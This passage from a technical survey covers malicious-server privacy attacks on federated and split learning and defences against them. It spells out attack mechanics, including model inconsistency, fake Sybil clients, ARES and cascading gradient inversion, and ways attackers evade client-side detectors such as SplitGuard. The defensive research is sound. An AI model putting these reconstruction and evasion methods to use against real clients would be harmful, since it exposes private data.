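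In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), the main server attaches an authentication code to the global model and passes both to several intermediate servers. A client stops training if it receives codes that don't match. Clients don't have to message each other directly, but the method presumably fails if the main server controls all the intermediate ones.

### Tying the masks to the model

Pasquini and colleagues also propose a change to secure aggregation that needs no extra messages. Normally, clients $i$ and $j$ generate their mask from a shared secret $s_{ij}$. In the modified protocol, they generate it from the secret and the model together, so client $i$ sends

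$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j > i} F(s_{ij}, \Theta_i) - \sum_{j < i} F(s_{ij}, \Theta_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is the client's update, $\Theta_i$ is the model it received, and $F$ is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret. Two clients' masks cancel only if the clients received the same model.

In the three-client attack, A might now use masks of 7 and 3, while B and C, who received a different model, subtract 2 and 9 instead. B and C have the same model as each other, so their shared mask, say 6, still cancels:

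$$(4 + 7 + 3) + (0 - 2 + 6) + (0 - 9 - 6) = 3$$

The server gets 3 instead of A's gradient of 4. Real masks are large random numbers, so the result would reveal nothing about A.

This method still needs the public-key infrastructure, because the server could otherwise impersonate B and C when A sets up its secrets. It also prevents the attack without alerting the clients, who see an ordinary round. Only the server knows that the sum is useless. A federation that wants to catch the server should also compare hashes.

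Neither method suits asynchronous training, in which clients legitimately work on different versions of the model at the same time. Pasquini and colleagues call that case an open problem. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, still lists model inconsistency as a threat and recommends that clients verify they have the same model. This check does not detect a server that sends the same malicious model to everyone.

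### Proving that the sum is correct

Clients can also ask the server to prove that it added up their updates correctly. One tool for this is a homomorphic hash, for which the hash of a sum equals the product of the individual hashes:

$$H(a + b) = H(a) \cdot H(b)$$

In a toy version, $H(x)$ is the remainder when $2^x$ is divided by 11. The honest gradients 4, 1 and 3 have the hashes 5, 2 and 8. The product of the hashes is 80, which leaves a remainder of 3. The correct sum of the gradients is 8, and $2^8 = 256$ also leaves a remainder of 3. If the server claimed a sum of 9, the hash would be 6, and anyone who had seen the three hashes would know that the claim was false.

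With such small numbers, an observer could find each gradient by trying every possibility. Real systems use very large numbers and often a commitment, which mixes the value with a random number to hide it and prevent its owner from changing it later. VerifyNet combines homomorphic hashes with masked updates, and VeriFL makes verification more efficient for large models.

Multiplying hashes is enough for a plain sum but not for a server that also filters out suspicious updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* handles this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the private numbers behind it. The clients publish commitments to their updates. The server compares each update $w_i$ with the sum of all the updates $\bar w$, keeps those that point in a similar enough direction and averages them. For each update, it has to prove whether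 the cosine similarity reaches a threshold $T$. Square roots and divisions are expensive to prove, so the design squares the condition:

$$\langle \bar w, w_i \rangle^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert \bar w \rVert^2\, \lVert w_i \rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w, w_i \rangle \ge 0$$

The proofs take minutes to generate and verify at the scale tested, and poisoning attacks reduced accuracy by less than 4% on average. The clients need a bulletin board whose entries nobody can edit or delete, a deadline for each round and a way to recognise genuine participants. A verifier then checks that the proof covers every signed submission made before the deadline, so the server can't leave one out without being detected.

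However, this design hides from clients whether the filter rejected their updates. So a client that planted a fingerprint or trigger, as in the tests for selective aggregation, couldn't tell whether the filter had removed it. The server also sees every update unmasked, so the proofs don't protect clients' data from the server.

In *PRoVeFL*, the other servers check the proof, so clients don't have to. Each server holds a share of the key needed to decrypt the result, and an honest server withholds its share if the proof fails.

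### Why a correct sum can still be part of an attack

In the three-client attack, the gradients are 4, 0 and 0, and the server correctly reports their sum as 4. The toy hashes are 5, 1 and 1. Their product is 5, which matches the remainder when $2^4 = 16$ is divided by 11, so the proof is valid even though the attack exposes A's gradient.

Proofs of aggregation check what the server does with the updates it receives, but most data reconstruction depends on the model it sent to clients beforehand. The server in *No More Guessing*, for example, changes only the model's parameters and needs to know little more than the range of the input features. The attack also depends on a correct sum, because errors would spoil the reconstruction.

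The proof also has to cover the next model. Pasquini and colleagues note that verifying the sum of the gradients is pointless if the server then computes the new parameters by itself. In FedSGD, a client that has the previous model, the verified sum and the learning rate can compute the next model and compare it with the one it receives. In FedAvg, the client can compare the received model with the verified average.

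If the clients repeat this check in every round, starting from a model they all agreed on, the server can't insert handcrafted weights between rounds. A hospital could easily check every round, but a phone that joins in round 500 would have to check the earlier proofs or rely on somebody it trusts who has. Even proofs for every round show only that each model was computed from the submitted updates, some of which the server may have written itself.

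### Fake clients

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic et al., 2023) demonstrates a Sybil attack that defeats both secure aggregation and distributed noise. The server fills a round with fake clients and includes only one real client. The fake clients all return zero, so the sum contains only the real client's update.

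The noise fails for a related reason. In distributed differential privacy, each of $M$ clients adds only part of the noise, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma c}{\sqrt{M - 1}}$$

Here $c$ is the limit on the length of an update and $\sigma$ sets the overall noise level. With 100 clients, each one adds noise with about a tenth of the intended standard deviation. If the other 99 are fake and add none, the real client is protected only by its own noise. Model inconsistency weakens this protection less, because the other clients are genuine and add their noise even when their gradients are zero.

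The server can reduce the remaining noise by averaging several copies of the same image. Boenisch and colleagues got these copies with their earlier trap weights, which can make up to 70 neurons leak the same image. Averaging works because the noise differs from copy to copy.

The server doesn't have to control everyone else in the round. In an experiment with 50 participants, each holding 20 images, Boenisch and colleagues varied how many were genuine:

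| Genuine clients, including the target | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's images that the server could isolate | 87% | 63% | 40% | 25% | 13% | 0% |

These images were still noisy, and their quality also fell as more genuine clients took part. (The text of the paper gives 95% instead of 87% for a target surrounded only by fakes.)

Such an attack is practical for a large company. Google researchers added 189 fake devices to the live training of the Gboard keyboard for a research project.

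Comparing models doesn't expose fake clients, because they can receive the same model as the target, sign the same hash and generate masks that cancel. A public-key infrastructure helps only if whoever issues the keys checks that each one belongs to a separate, genuine participant. Hospitals in a small federation can do that because they know one another. Phone users can't, and as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes, they have to trust the server to choose each group of clients fairly.

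*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that secure aggregation requires trust in the server or in a third party that can vouch for the clients. It concludes that secure aggregation is unnecessary. That goes too far, because secure aggregation still protects clients from a server that follows the protocol, and from an intruder who can read the server's data but can't register new devices.

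### Randomly chosen clients as auditors

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) proposes a system that limits what fake clients can achieve. The server must combine the updates inside a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program and can prove to others which code is running. The isolated program, called an enclave, adds all the noise, so fake clients can't reduce it.

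An enclave alone isn't enough, because the server can restart it from an old saved copy. This matters for DP-FTRL, the training method they use, in which the noise in each round depends on the noise in earlier rounds. Suppose the noise in a round is 50 and client A's update is 4. The server runs the round with A and some fake clients and gets 54. It then restarts the enclave from the saved copy, runs the same round with only fake clients, and gets 50, so it can subtract to find A's update.

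To prevent this, randomly chosen clients have to approve each round:

1. The enclave reads a chain of records from earlier rounds. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, and the latest names the auditors for this round.
2. The auditors check that the enclave is running the right code and that they haven't already approved another round that continues from the same record. If everything is in order, they sign.
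3. When enough auditors have signed, the enclave randomly picks the next auditors and adds a new record.
4. The clients taking part in training check this record and send their encrypted updates. The enclave releases only the noisy sum.

A restarted enclave would need a second set of signatures for the same point in the chain, and an honest auditor won't sign twice.

Choosing auditors at random makes collusion difficult. If 10% of all clients work for the server, the probability that eight independently chosen auditors are all colluders is $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. If the server could choose the auditors, it would pick eight colluders.

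Eight auditors would still be too few in practice. Over 10,000 rounds, the chance that at least one group consists entirely of colluders rises to about $10^{-4}$. Phones also drop out, and if each auditor has a 10% chance of doing so, all eight will respond in only 43% of rounds, so requiring every signature would repeatedly stop the training.

Takagi and Hasegawa therefore use more auditors and accept a majority large enough to prevent two conflicting approvals. They calculate that 129 auditors are enough if 10% of clients collude and 10% drop out. Over 10,000 rounds with ten million clients, the chances of a privacy failure and of an interruption are then each at most $10^{-8}$.

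The paper doesn't state how many of the 129 auditors must sign in this case, but 86 would work. Two conflicting approvals would then need 172 signatures, so at least 43 of the 129 auditors would have to sign both. On average, about 13 auditors are colluders, and the chance of having 43 or more is about $5 \times 10^{-13}$ per round, or $5 \times 10^{-9}$ over 10,000 rounds.

Clients send and receive little extra data. An auditor downloads about 5 kilobytes and returns a 64-byte signature. With ten million clients, most phones would never serve as auditors, even over 10,000 rounds. Each client that takes part in training also downloads about 5 kilobytes of evidence and sends 144 extra bytes.

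These figures depend on several assumptions:

- A public-key infrastructure certifies the list of clients and guarantees that at most 10% of them collude. The system limits the damage from fake clients, but somebody else has to keep their number down.
- Every client can be reached when it is needed, apart from the 10% that drop out. If only half are available, colluders could make up 20% of the candidates, and the system needs more auditors.
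- All clients agree on the starting state, which is a lot to ask of ten million phones.
- The enclave keeps its secrets and runs its code correctly. Takagi and Hasegawa acknowledge that attackers have broken enclaves by manipulating the processor's voltage and have extracted the keys that enclaves use to prove their identity. They suggest running the enclave on a cloud company's machines, where the server's operator has no physical access, but clients then have to trust the cloud company.

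Unlike the other methods in this section, the system guarantees privacy whatever model the server sends, because the enclave limits each client's influence and adds enough noise to hide it. Protecting the data therefore doesn't require anyone to decide whether the weights are harmless. The guarantee covers only privacy, so the server could still send out a model with a backdoor.

### Does secure aggregation rule out targeted overfitting?

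El Mestari and colleagues claim that clients using mask-based secure aggregation don't need to look for targeted overfitting, in which the server gives victims a model built only from their updates. They argue that the masking makes this attack impossible because the masks cancel only across the full set of participants, so the sum of any smaller group's masked updates would be meaningless.

That isn't quite true even without a clever attack, because practical protocols allow for dropouts. If a protocol tolerates 16 dropouts among 50 clients, a server that falsely reports 16 of them missing gets a valid sum of the other 34. The limit on dropouts does stop the server from isolating one client or a handful this way.

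Model inconsistency avoids that limit. In the three-client example, nobody drops out and all the masks cancel, but the sum is A's gradient alone. The server can use it to update A's model and repeat this until the model has memorised A's data. B and C would receive a disabled model each time, so the server would probably have to alternate these rounds with honest ones, which would slow the overfitting. The two-parameter version would not work here because it isolates the gradient of only those two parameters. Tying the masks to the model prevents this attack completely.

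Checking that clients have the same model doesn't block fake clients. The server can put a target client, A, in a round with only fake clients and train everyone else in a separate, honest round. Everyone in A's round has the same model, so the hashes match and the masks cancel. The genuine clients in the other round see normal training. A gets back a model built from its own update, just as it would without secure aggregation.

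The claim therefore holds only if the masks depend on the model and enough of the participants in every round are genuine. A phone can't verify that the other participants are genuine, so it still has a reason to test for targeted overfitting. The fingerprint test is a natural choice because it worked best with a single victim, and a client surrounded by fakes that return zero is the only contributor to the sum. However, El Mestari and colleagues didn't test it under secure aggregation.

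## How attackers adapt to detectors

The first malicious-server attacks that worked on large batches added layers to the model, and a client can stop them by comparing the model with the agreed architecture. Trap weights, Scale-MIA and paired weights pass that comparison because they change only the parameters, but they leave copying filters or regular patterns in the weights. The fishing attack also keeps the architecture unchanged, but a client can detect it with D-SNR because one example's gradient dominates the others. Garov and colleagues then built SEER to pass both D-SNR and a check for copying filters. Carletti and colleagues detected SEER and the later Geminio by comparing each new model with the client's previous one, a check that did not exist when either attack appeared.

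Newer attacks are not always designed with the latest detectors in mind. ARES appeared after the work of Carletti and colleagues, but it returns to the earlier method of setting weights by rules.

### ARES: recovering images through existing layers

A linear layer deep inside a network leaks features, so the attacker still has to recover the client's image from them. Trap weights copy the image through the convolutional layers, but this works poorly if the client has normalised the image to an average of zero, because each ReLU sets the negative half of the values to zero. *ARES* (Gong et al., March 2026) proposed another way to recover the image from the features.

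The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights, so that each feature is a different mixture of pixels. It then uses the binning method in an existing linear layer to separate the examples and obtain the features of each one. Finally, it calculates which image would produce those features.

That last step usually has more unknowns than equations. It works because images are compressible, meaning that when an image is written as a sum of wave patterns, as in a JPEG file, most of the coefficients are close to zero. Suppose an image has four coefficients, and the server knows only that $a + 2b + c + 3d = 6$ and $2a + b - c + d = 3$. Infinitely many images fit, but only one has a single non-zero coefficient, $b = 3$. ARES looks for the solution with the fewest large coefficients and needs no auxiliary images.

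The table gives the average peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 decibels the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and at 40 it is a hundredth.

| Batch size | ARES, CIFAR-10 | ARES, ImageNet | ARES, skin photographs | Imprint attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.3 | 104.9 | 120.9 | 17.4 |
| 64 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 70.0 | 17.2 |
| 256 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 15.1 |

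The comparison puts the imprint attack at a disadvantage because Gong and colleagues ran it behind copying filters instead of in an inserted layer. Scale-MIA, which also uses existing layers, reached 27 to 29 decibels on CIFAR-10. An average in decibels can also hide failures, since a few near-perfect images raise it a lot.

The convolutional network in these tests was small, with two convolutional layers, two linear layers and no pooling, so the results don't show whether ARES works in networks that discard some of the image information.

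### Which checks should catch ARES

Gong and colleagues tested ARES against added noise, two ways of coarsening the gradient, image augmentation and secure aggregation, none of which is a detector. They cite none of the three studies of client-side detection by Garov and colleagues, Wang and Li, and Carletti and colleagues, and they leave "targeted defenses" to future work. The analysis below is therefore inferred from the settings they published.

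ARES sets its biases by the binning method, so each bias is lower than the one before. The bias score as printed checks only for rising biases, so it would miss them. For eight bins and a standard normal distribution, the first seven biases are 1.15, 0.67, 0.32, 0, −0.32, −0.67 and −1.15. The gaps between them range from 0.32 to 0.48, so the test for even spacing would also miss them unless its tolerance were generous. Testing for falling as well as rising order would catch them.

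The weights are much easier to recognise. All the rows in the manipulated linear layer are identical, so neuron diversity is zero. With 1,024 neurons, the rank ratio is about 0.001, compared with a standard threshold of 0.8. In the version for networks made only of linear layers, the first layer has random weights and would pass both tests, but the second has identical rows and would fail.

The filter test would probably miss ARES because it examines only the first convolutional layer, and ARES puts its copying filters in the later ones. A test extended to those layers may need to score each grid of weights separately, since a filter there has one grid per input channel. The paper's description can be read as a 1 in the centre of every grid and zeros elsewhere. On that reading, for a filter with 12 channels, the largest entry divided by the sum of the others is 1/11, or 0.09, which looks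 normal. The same calculation on a single grid gives infinity because the other entries are all zero.

D-SNR would probably miss ARES, as it missed the imprint attack. The loss check should work in later rounds, because the server has overwritten most of what the model had learned. When secure aggregation is used, ARES sends each client a model with different active filters, and clients that compare hashes of their models would notice the difference immediately.

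### Attacks that need no manipulation

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Meybodi, September 2026) describes a passive and an active attack. Whenever the server recovers an example, it computes that example's contribution to the gradient and subtracts it, which may isolate another example.

In the two-neuron example from the section on parameters, one neuron responds only to (6, 1), so the server recovers that input by dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient. The other neuron responds to both inputs and has a weight gradient of (4, 2) and a bias gradient of 1. Subtracting the contribution of (6, 1), which is (3, 0.5) to the weight gradient and 0.5 to the bias gradient, leaves (1, 1.5) and 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives (2, 3). The imprint attack needs uniform neurons for this subtraction, but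 the cascade doesn't because the server calculates each contribution separately.

The passive version recovered 94% to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from an honestly trained network. As with any passive attack, no client-side check can detect it. But the attack requires a network that begins with a linear layer and a ReLU, and a client that returns a single gradient. Few image classifiers begin with these layers, but models for tabular data often do.

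The active version recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred examples on many datasets. It mainly changes the biases of the first layer to control how many examples activate each neuron. Neuron diversity, weight entropy and the rank ratio don't use biases, so they might miss this attack. A client could instead count how many of its own examples activate each neuron. In the idealised pattern behind the attack, about three quarters of the neurons are activated by four or fewer examples in a batch of 128, whereas a freshly initialised neuron is activated by about half of the batch. This test is only a suggestion, and honest training can also produce rarely active neurons.

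Other recent attacks avoid manipulation altogether. *TIGER* (2026), which reconstructs text from the gradients of Transformers, and *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026), which reconstructs images, both assume an honest-but-curious server. Both note that clients may expose a malicious server by inspecting the model. *No More Guessing* does assume a malicious server, but it doesn't address detection because its clients never check the model.

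### Split learning and SplitGuard's probes

Split learning has a longer record of attackers and defenders responding to each other. The client computes the first few layers of a network and sends their output to the server, which computes the rest. The server sends back a gradient, which the client uses to update its own layers.

The server therefore controls what the client's layers learn. In the feature-space hijacking attack, which Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi published in 2021, the server first trains an encoder and a decoder on public images. It then steers the client's layers until their output resembles the encoder's, so the decoder can turn this output back into private images.

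The client can't rule out an attack by asking for the model's accuracy, because the server can train a separate model honestly and report that model's accuracy instead. Training a simple classifier on the client's own output doesn't help either. *SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) tested this with a server that trained the client's layers on random labels. On MNIST, the classifier was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% under honest training.

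The detector relies on the hijacking attack ignoring the labels. The client occasionally sends a probe batch with random labels and discards the resulting update to its own layers. An honest server returns an unusual gradient for such a batch because the labels contradict what the model has learned, while a hijacking server returns much the same gradient as usual.

Let $F$ be the gradients from probe batches and $R$ those from ordinary batches, which the client splits at random into $R_1$ and $R_2$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the sums of two sets of gradients, and $d$ the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

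$$S = \frac{\theta(F,R)\, d(F,R) - \theta(R_1,R_2)\, d(R_1,R_2)}{d(F,R) + d(R_1,R_2) + \varepsilon} \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7S}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the probes differ from ordinary batches by an angle of 1 radian and a length of 3, while the two random halves differ by 0.3 and 0.5. Then $S$ is 0.81 and the score is 0.997. If the probes differ no more than the random halves do, $S$ is 0 and the score is 0.5. The experiments used a threshold of 0.9.

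The table compares a fast rule, which relies on the latest score, with a voting rule, which waits for several groups of scores. It gives detection times as fractions of the first pass through the data. Both rules caught the attack in all 100 runs on every dataset.

| Dataset | False positives, fast | Detection time, fast | False positives, voting | Detection time, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
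| Fashion-MNIST | 9% | 1.6% | 0% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 11% | 2% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 12% | 11% | 65% |

The voting rule gives the attacker more time to reconstruct images. Even with this extra time, the CIFAR reconstructions lacked the distinguishing features of the originals, but the MNIST reconstructions were more accurate.

### Two answers to the probes

A malicious server can try to hide from SplitGuard by making its gradients depend on the labels. Erdoğan and colleagues tested a server that returned the average of the hijacking gradient and an honest one. The scores rose, but both rules still detected the attack in every run.

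The other way to evade detection is to recognise the probes. A server that sees the labels can notice a batch on which the model suddenly does badly, return a gradient from an honest model for that batch, and keep hijacking the others. The gradients for the probes then differ greatly from those for ordinary batches, as SplitGuard expects of an honest server. SplitSpy (Fu et al., 2023) works this way.

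To stop the server from spotting probes by their low accuracy, SplitGuard suggests randomising only 4 labels in a batch of 64. For an MNIST model with 98% accuracy, accuracy on a probe then falls only to about 92%. The server may still notice, because it would see about five errors instead of one. If errors are independent, five or more occur in about 1% of ordinary batches but in more than half of the probes. SplitGuard also suggests a stronger defence, in which clients keep the labels and the final layers to themselves so that the server can't see the accuracy.

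Fu and colleagues also proposed a detector that sends no probes. Under honest training, examples with the same label should produce more similar gradients than examples with different labels, and hijacking weakens that difference. However, the detector has at least seven settings to tune.

### SplitOut's outlier test

Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, also avoid probes, but with a simpler method. Before training starts, the client trains a local copy of the whole network on about 1% of its data, which takes only seven to nine batches in most of the tests. The gradients from this run serve as examples of honest behaviour. The client then applies the local outlier factor, the same measure that BaFFLe uses, to each gradient from the server:

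$$\text{LOF}(p) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{q \in N_k(p)} \frac{\rho(q)}{\rho(p)}$$

Here $N_k(p)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of gradient $p$, and $\rho$ is the density of points around a gradient. A value near 1 is normal. The value is 4 if the neighbours are in regions four times as dense as the region around $p$. The client stops training if most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

SplitOut detected every run of the hijacking attack, SplitSpy and an attack that plants a backdoor in the client's layers. It also detected 98% to 100% of the runs in which the server averaged honest and hijacking objectives. The false positive rate was zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, and using more local data reduced it. The client usually detected the first three attacks after about ten batches, the earliest point at which the rule allows a decision.

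The test still caught every hijacking run when the client's local copy had 1.8 million parameters and the real network had 3.3 million. In this setup, it needed 75% of the local data, and its false positive rates on the CIFAR datasets were 4% and 6%.

These results are strong, but SplitSpy is adaptive only against SplitGuard. It is designed to recognise probes, and SplitOut sends none. The averaging server comes closer to an adaptive attack on SplitOut, but it used a fixed mixture and didn't adjust its gradients to resemble honest ones. All the attacks also began at the start of training. Honest gradients change as a model learns, so a test fitted to early gradients may raise false alarms later, a problem Erdoğan and colleagues leave open.

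### Can an attack be both effective and stealthy?

Wang and Li claim in *Hear No Evil* that malicious attacks in federated learning "cannot be both highly effective in reconstructing private data and sufficiently stealthy". This is a pattern in the attacks they reviewed, though they call it an inherent limitation. To prove it, they would have to define effectiveness and stealth and cover every way of manipulating a model. The paper does none of this, and its main derivation concerns the 1/e limit, which has no bearing on detection.

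The longer version of the claim is weaker because it allows for attacks that leave no traces, provided they depend on strong assumptions about the model and the training. Wang and Li accept that SEER leaves no conspicuous traces in the weights or gradients, but they dismiss it because it needs batch normalisation and clients that take a single step. In a federation that meets both conditions, SEER was a counterexample to the short version until Carletti and colleagues found that it changes the model's behaviour.

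Wang and Li give a general reason to expect a trade-off. The client wants a model that classifies well and a malicious server wants one that leaks data, so optimising for the server's goal must move the model away from the client's. But very different parameters can give the same losses on a client's data, and a client can notice only what its checks measure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, though their theorem doesn't cover data reconstruction.

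The cascading attack is better evidence against a general trade-off. The claimed trade-off concerns malicious servers, so it doesn't cover the attack's passive version. But how much a malicious server has to change the model depends on how much the honest model already leaks. If the network begins with a linear layer, a server can recover almost a whole batch without changing anything. The trade-off is more plausible for deep convolutional networks, where an honest gradient reveals much less about a large batch.

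### Which detectors have faced an adaptive attacker

Wang and Li's claim would be more convincing if attackers had tried to evade the detectors and failed, but few published tests allowed them to try.

| Detector | Adaptive attack tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D-SNR (Garov and colleagues) | Fishing, weakened to lower the score | Caught most successful attacks |
| D-SNR (Garov and colleagues) | SEER, built to pass | Missed it |
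| Warm-up detector (Wang and Li) | None | Unknown |
| Weight, loss and gradient checks (Carletti and colleagues) | None | Unknown |
| SplitGuard | Server that averages both objectives | Caught every run |
| SplitGuard | SplitSpy, built to recognise probes | Missed it |
| SplitOut | Server that averages both objectives | Caught 98% to 100% of runs |

Carletti and colleagues tested the attacks only as published. That was a fair test of the attackers' claims of stealth, and the perfect detection rate refutes those claims. But it doesn't show what would happen if the server knew the checks and their thresholds, which are now public. In both cases in the table where researchers designed a new attack around a particular detector, the attack evaded it.

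According to Carletti and colleagues, a future attack would have to leave the architecture unchanged, and the manipulated model would have to behave consistently with the one the client trained before. To pass the other checks, the weights would also have to look like the product of ordinary training, and no example's gradient could stand out. If clients compare hashes, the server would have to send every client the same model. Under FedAvg, the manipulation would also have to survive several steps of local training. No published result shows whether an attack could meet all these conditions and still recover useful data.

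The attacker may not need to recover much, since even one medical scan can be worth stealing. A weak attack that nobody notices may therefore be more dangerous than a strong one that clients detect at once. In the fishing experiment of Garov and colleagues, reducing the multiplier from 400 to 100 made the attack succeed on fewer batches but doubled the share of batches on which it succeeded undetected. A convincing test of the newer checks would hold the false positive rate fixed, let the attacker tune the attack with full knowledge of the detector, and measure what the server recovers in rounds without an alarm.

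## Who controls the client software

All of these detectors run on the client, so an attacker who writes the client's software doesn't need to evade them. The attacker can delete a detector, set its thresholds too high to trigger, or let it run and ignore the result. The attacker would also have no reason to manipulate the model, since a photo app could upload the user's whole album instead of using SEER to recover one image from a batch.

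Most published attacks are designed for a server that can't change the client software. Fowl and colleagues let the server change only the model, and note that a company using a platform's federated-learning service can't make other people's phones send raw data. In the attack by Boenisch and colleagues, the clients compute their gradients as usual, whether the attacker is the company that runs the training, a rogue employee or an outsider who has taken over the server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), which covers honest-but-curious servers, rules out changes to the client's execution and describes its assumption as the one behind most deployed systems.

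The assumption that the server controls the model but not the client fits the platform service well, because the platform writes the client. It also fits the employee and the outsider, as long as they can't change the app. It doesn't fit a company that supplies both the app and the server, because only the company's own policies and the risk that somebody notices keep it from changing the app.

The risk of being caught changing the app is one reason a dishonest company might still attack through the model. An app update goes to millions of phones and stays there, so researchers have time to take it apart, while a manipulated model can go to one phone for one round. A detector in the app makes attacks through the model harder and pushes the company towards changing the app instead. Outsiders are more likely to catch that change, but only if they examine the app.

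### Dishonest operators and breached servers

A detector is much more useful if the operator is honest and an intruder has broken into its training server. The intruder can send manipulated models immediately, but to remove the detector they would also have to break into the system that builds and signs the app, and then wait for phones to install the update. The same applies to a rogue employee who has access to the training server but not to app releases.

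The detector has to be part of the installed app. If it is in the training program that the client downloads each round, whoever controls the server can leave it out.

The downloaded program can also be dangerous. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system in which the server can send phones a database query that selects records to upload. The phones encrypt these records, and a separate policy limits what the server can do with them. Without such protection, a program that can select records could send them directly to the server. The installed app should therefore restrict what a downloaded program may return, for example by accepting only gradients of the agreed model.

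### Four arrangements

In some systems, such as Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType, one company supplies both the app and the server. The company can change the client with any update, and in these two cases it also makes the phone's operating system. Users normally can't add their own detector because they can't access the model inside the app. The company's built-in checks can protect users from intruders, but not from the company itself.

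In the platform service that Fowl and colleagues describe, the operating system trains models for other companies' apps. This is the best arrangement for phone users. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) had already pointed out that if a server may alter its models, the user or "a provider trusted by the user" has to vet each one. The operating system's maker can do this by keeping the previous model for comparison and running the weight, gradient and loss checks. It could also compare the models that different phones receive.

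However, the operating system can protect only data that the app can't already read. A keyboard app can read everything the user types. If it also has its own internet connection, its developer can collect the text directly, even if the operating system vets the models carefully.

Hospitals and banks that run their own client have the most control. They can audit the code, store every model they receive and run slow checks in every round. But they lose this advantage if they automatically install the coordinator's software updates, because the coordinator then controls the client.

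Some security designs take control of the software away from the client. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the organisation running the training is trustworthy and that attackers may have compromised the clients. That organisation writes the training program. Protected hardware on each client records the program's steps and how it uses important variables, and the server discards the client's update if the record differs from the expected one. This protects the server from clients but does not protect clients from the server. If a hospital added its own gradient check to the program, the server would probably discard its updates.

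*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's OpenFL can run a client's training inside an enclave, partly to protect the developer's model from copying. If the enclave hides the model from the client, such as a hospital, the client can't inspect it. Any checks for attacks then have to be part of the program in the enclave, and the hospital should insist on reviewing that program before it joins.

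The last arrangement is for devices too weak to train a model. A sensor might hand the work to a nearby gateway, or a watch to a phone. Alkharsh, Abadi and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 29 such systems, distinguish between the owner of the data, the machine that does the training, and whoever administers that machine. A hospital that runs the gateway for its own sensors can use the same checks as before. If the gateway belongs to the company that runs the server, the sensor may be giving its raw data to the party that federated learning was supposed to keep it from.

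The device also can't easily tell whether the other machine did the work properly. A valid authentication code shows who sent an update and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the sender ran the agreed training. Alkharsh and colleagues demonstrated this on Raspberry Pi computers. In 19 of the 29 systems, the device or its owner still does part of the training, so it could at least check the gradients it gets back, as in split learning. Keeping the labels on the device does not guarantee their privacy, because the review showed that those gradients can reveal them.

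| Arrangement | Who can change the client code | Useful checks | What the data's owner must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company supplies the app and the server | The company | Checks built into the app, against intruders and rogue employees | The company and its release process |
| An operating system trains models for other companies' apps | The operating system's maker | Weight, gradient and behaviour checks, and comparisons between phones | The operating system's maker, and the app with any data it can read directly |
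| A hospital or bank runs its own audited client | The hospital or bank | All of them, if it can read the model | Its own staff, and the software it hasn't reviewed |
| A weak device delegates the training | The administrator of the other machine | Checks run by that machine, plus checks on whatever it sends back | The administrator of the other machine |

### What published code can prove

Several kinds of evidence can help outsiders find out what a client program does, but each covers only part of the problem. For example, if a company publishes the source code of its client, including a detector, anyone can check whether the detector works, but they can't tell whether their phone runs that code.

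A reproducible build lets anyone check that a program was built from a given source. Anyone who follows the published build instructions gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. If the program on the phone also has that hash, it contains the detector.

A public log makes it harder for the company to send one user a special version. The log lists the hash of every release, and outsiders can detect any attempt to delete or change an entry. If the company gives one user a version without the detector and leaves it out of the log, the user can discover that it is missing. If the company lists that version, everybody can see an unexplained release.

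Attestation identifies the program that is actually running. As Takagi and Hasegawa explain, the hardware produces a report with a hash of the running code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Another computer can check the signature and compare the hash with a91f. A match proves which program is running, but somebody still has to read the source to know whether the program is safe.

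Google has introduced a public log for its Android apps. It covers production apps released after 1 May 2026, including Google Play Services, as well as updatable parts of the operating system, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. Google gives the example of an attacker who modifies one of its apps and signs it with the real key. The signature would look valid, but the app would be missing from the log.

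The log is therefore a good defence against an intruder who tampers with an app, but much less of one against a dishonest operator. Google says the log ensures that its apps are "exactly what we intended to build and distribute" (quoted in The Hacker News, *android apps get public verification*, 2026). If Google intended to remove a detector, the new version would appear in the log like any other, because an entry identifies a release without showing what its code does.

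Eichner and colleagues explain that few phones have suitable hardware for attesting the client code, and that the code often has to go into apps that are proprietary or that other companies build in a way nobody can reproduce. Google therefore publishes the source of its client code but doesn't attest the code on the phone. If the client includes a detector, a user can read its source but can't easily prove that the app uses it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes verifying the code on a device as "possible but difficult" and adds that some federated-learning clients remain closed source.

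### Google's server-side training

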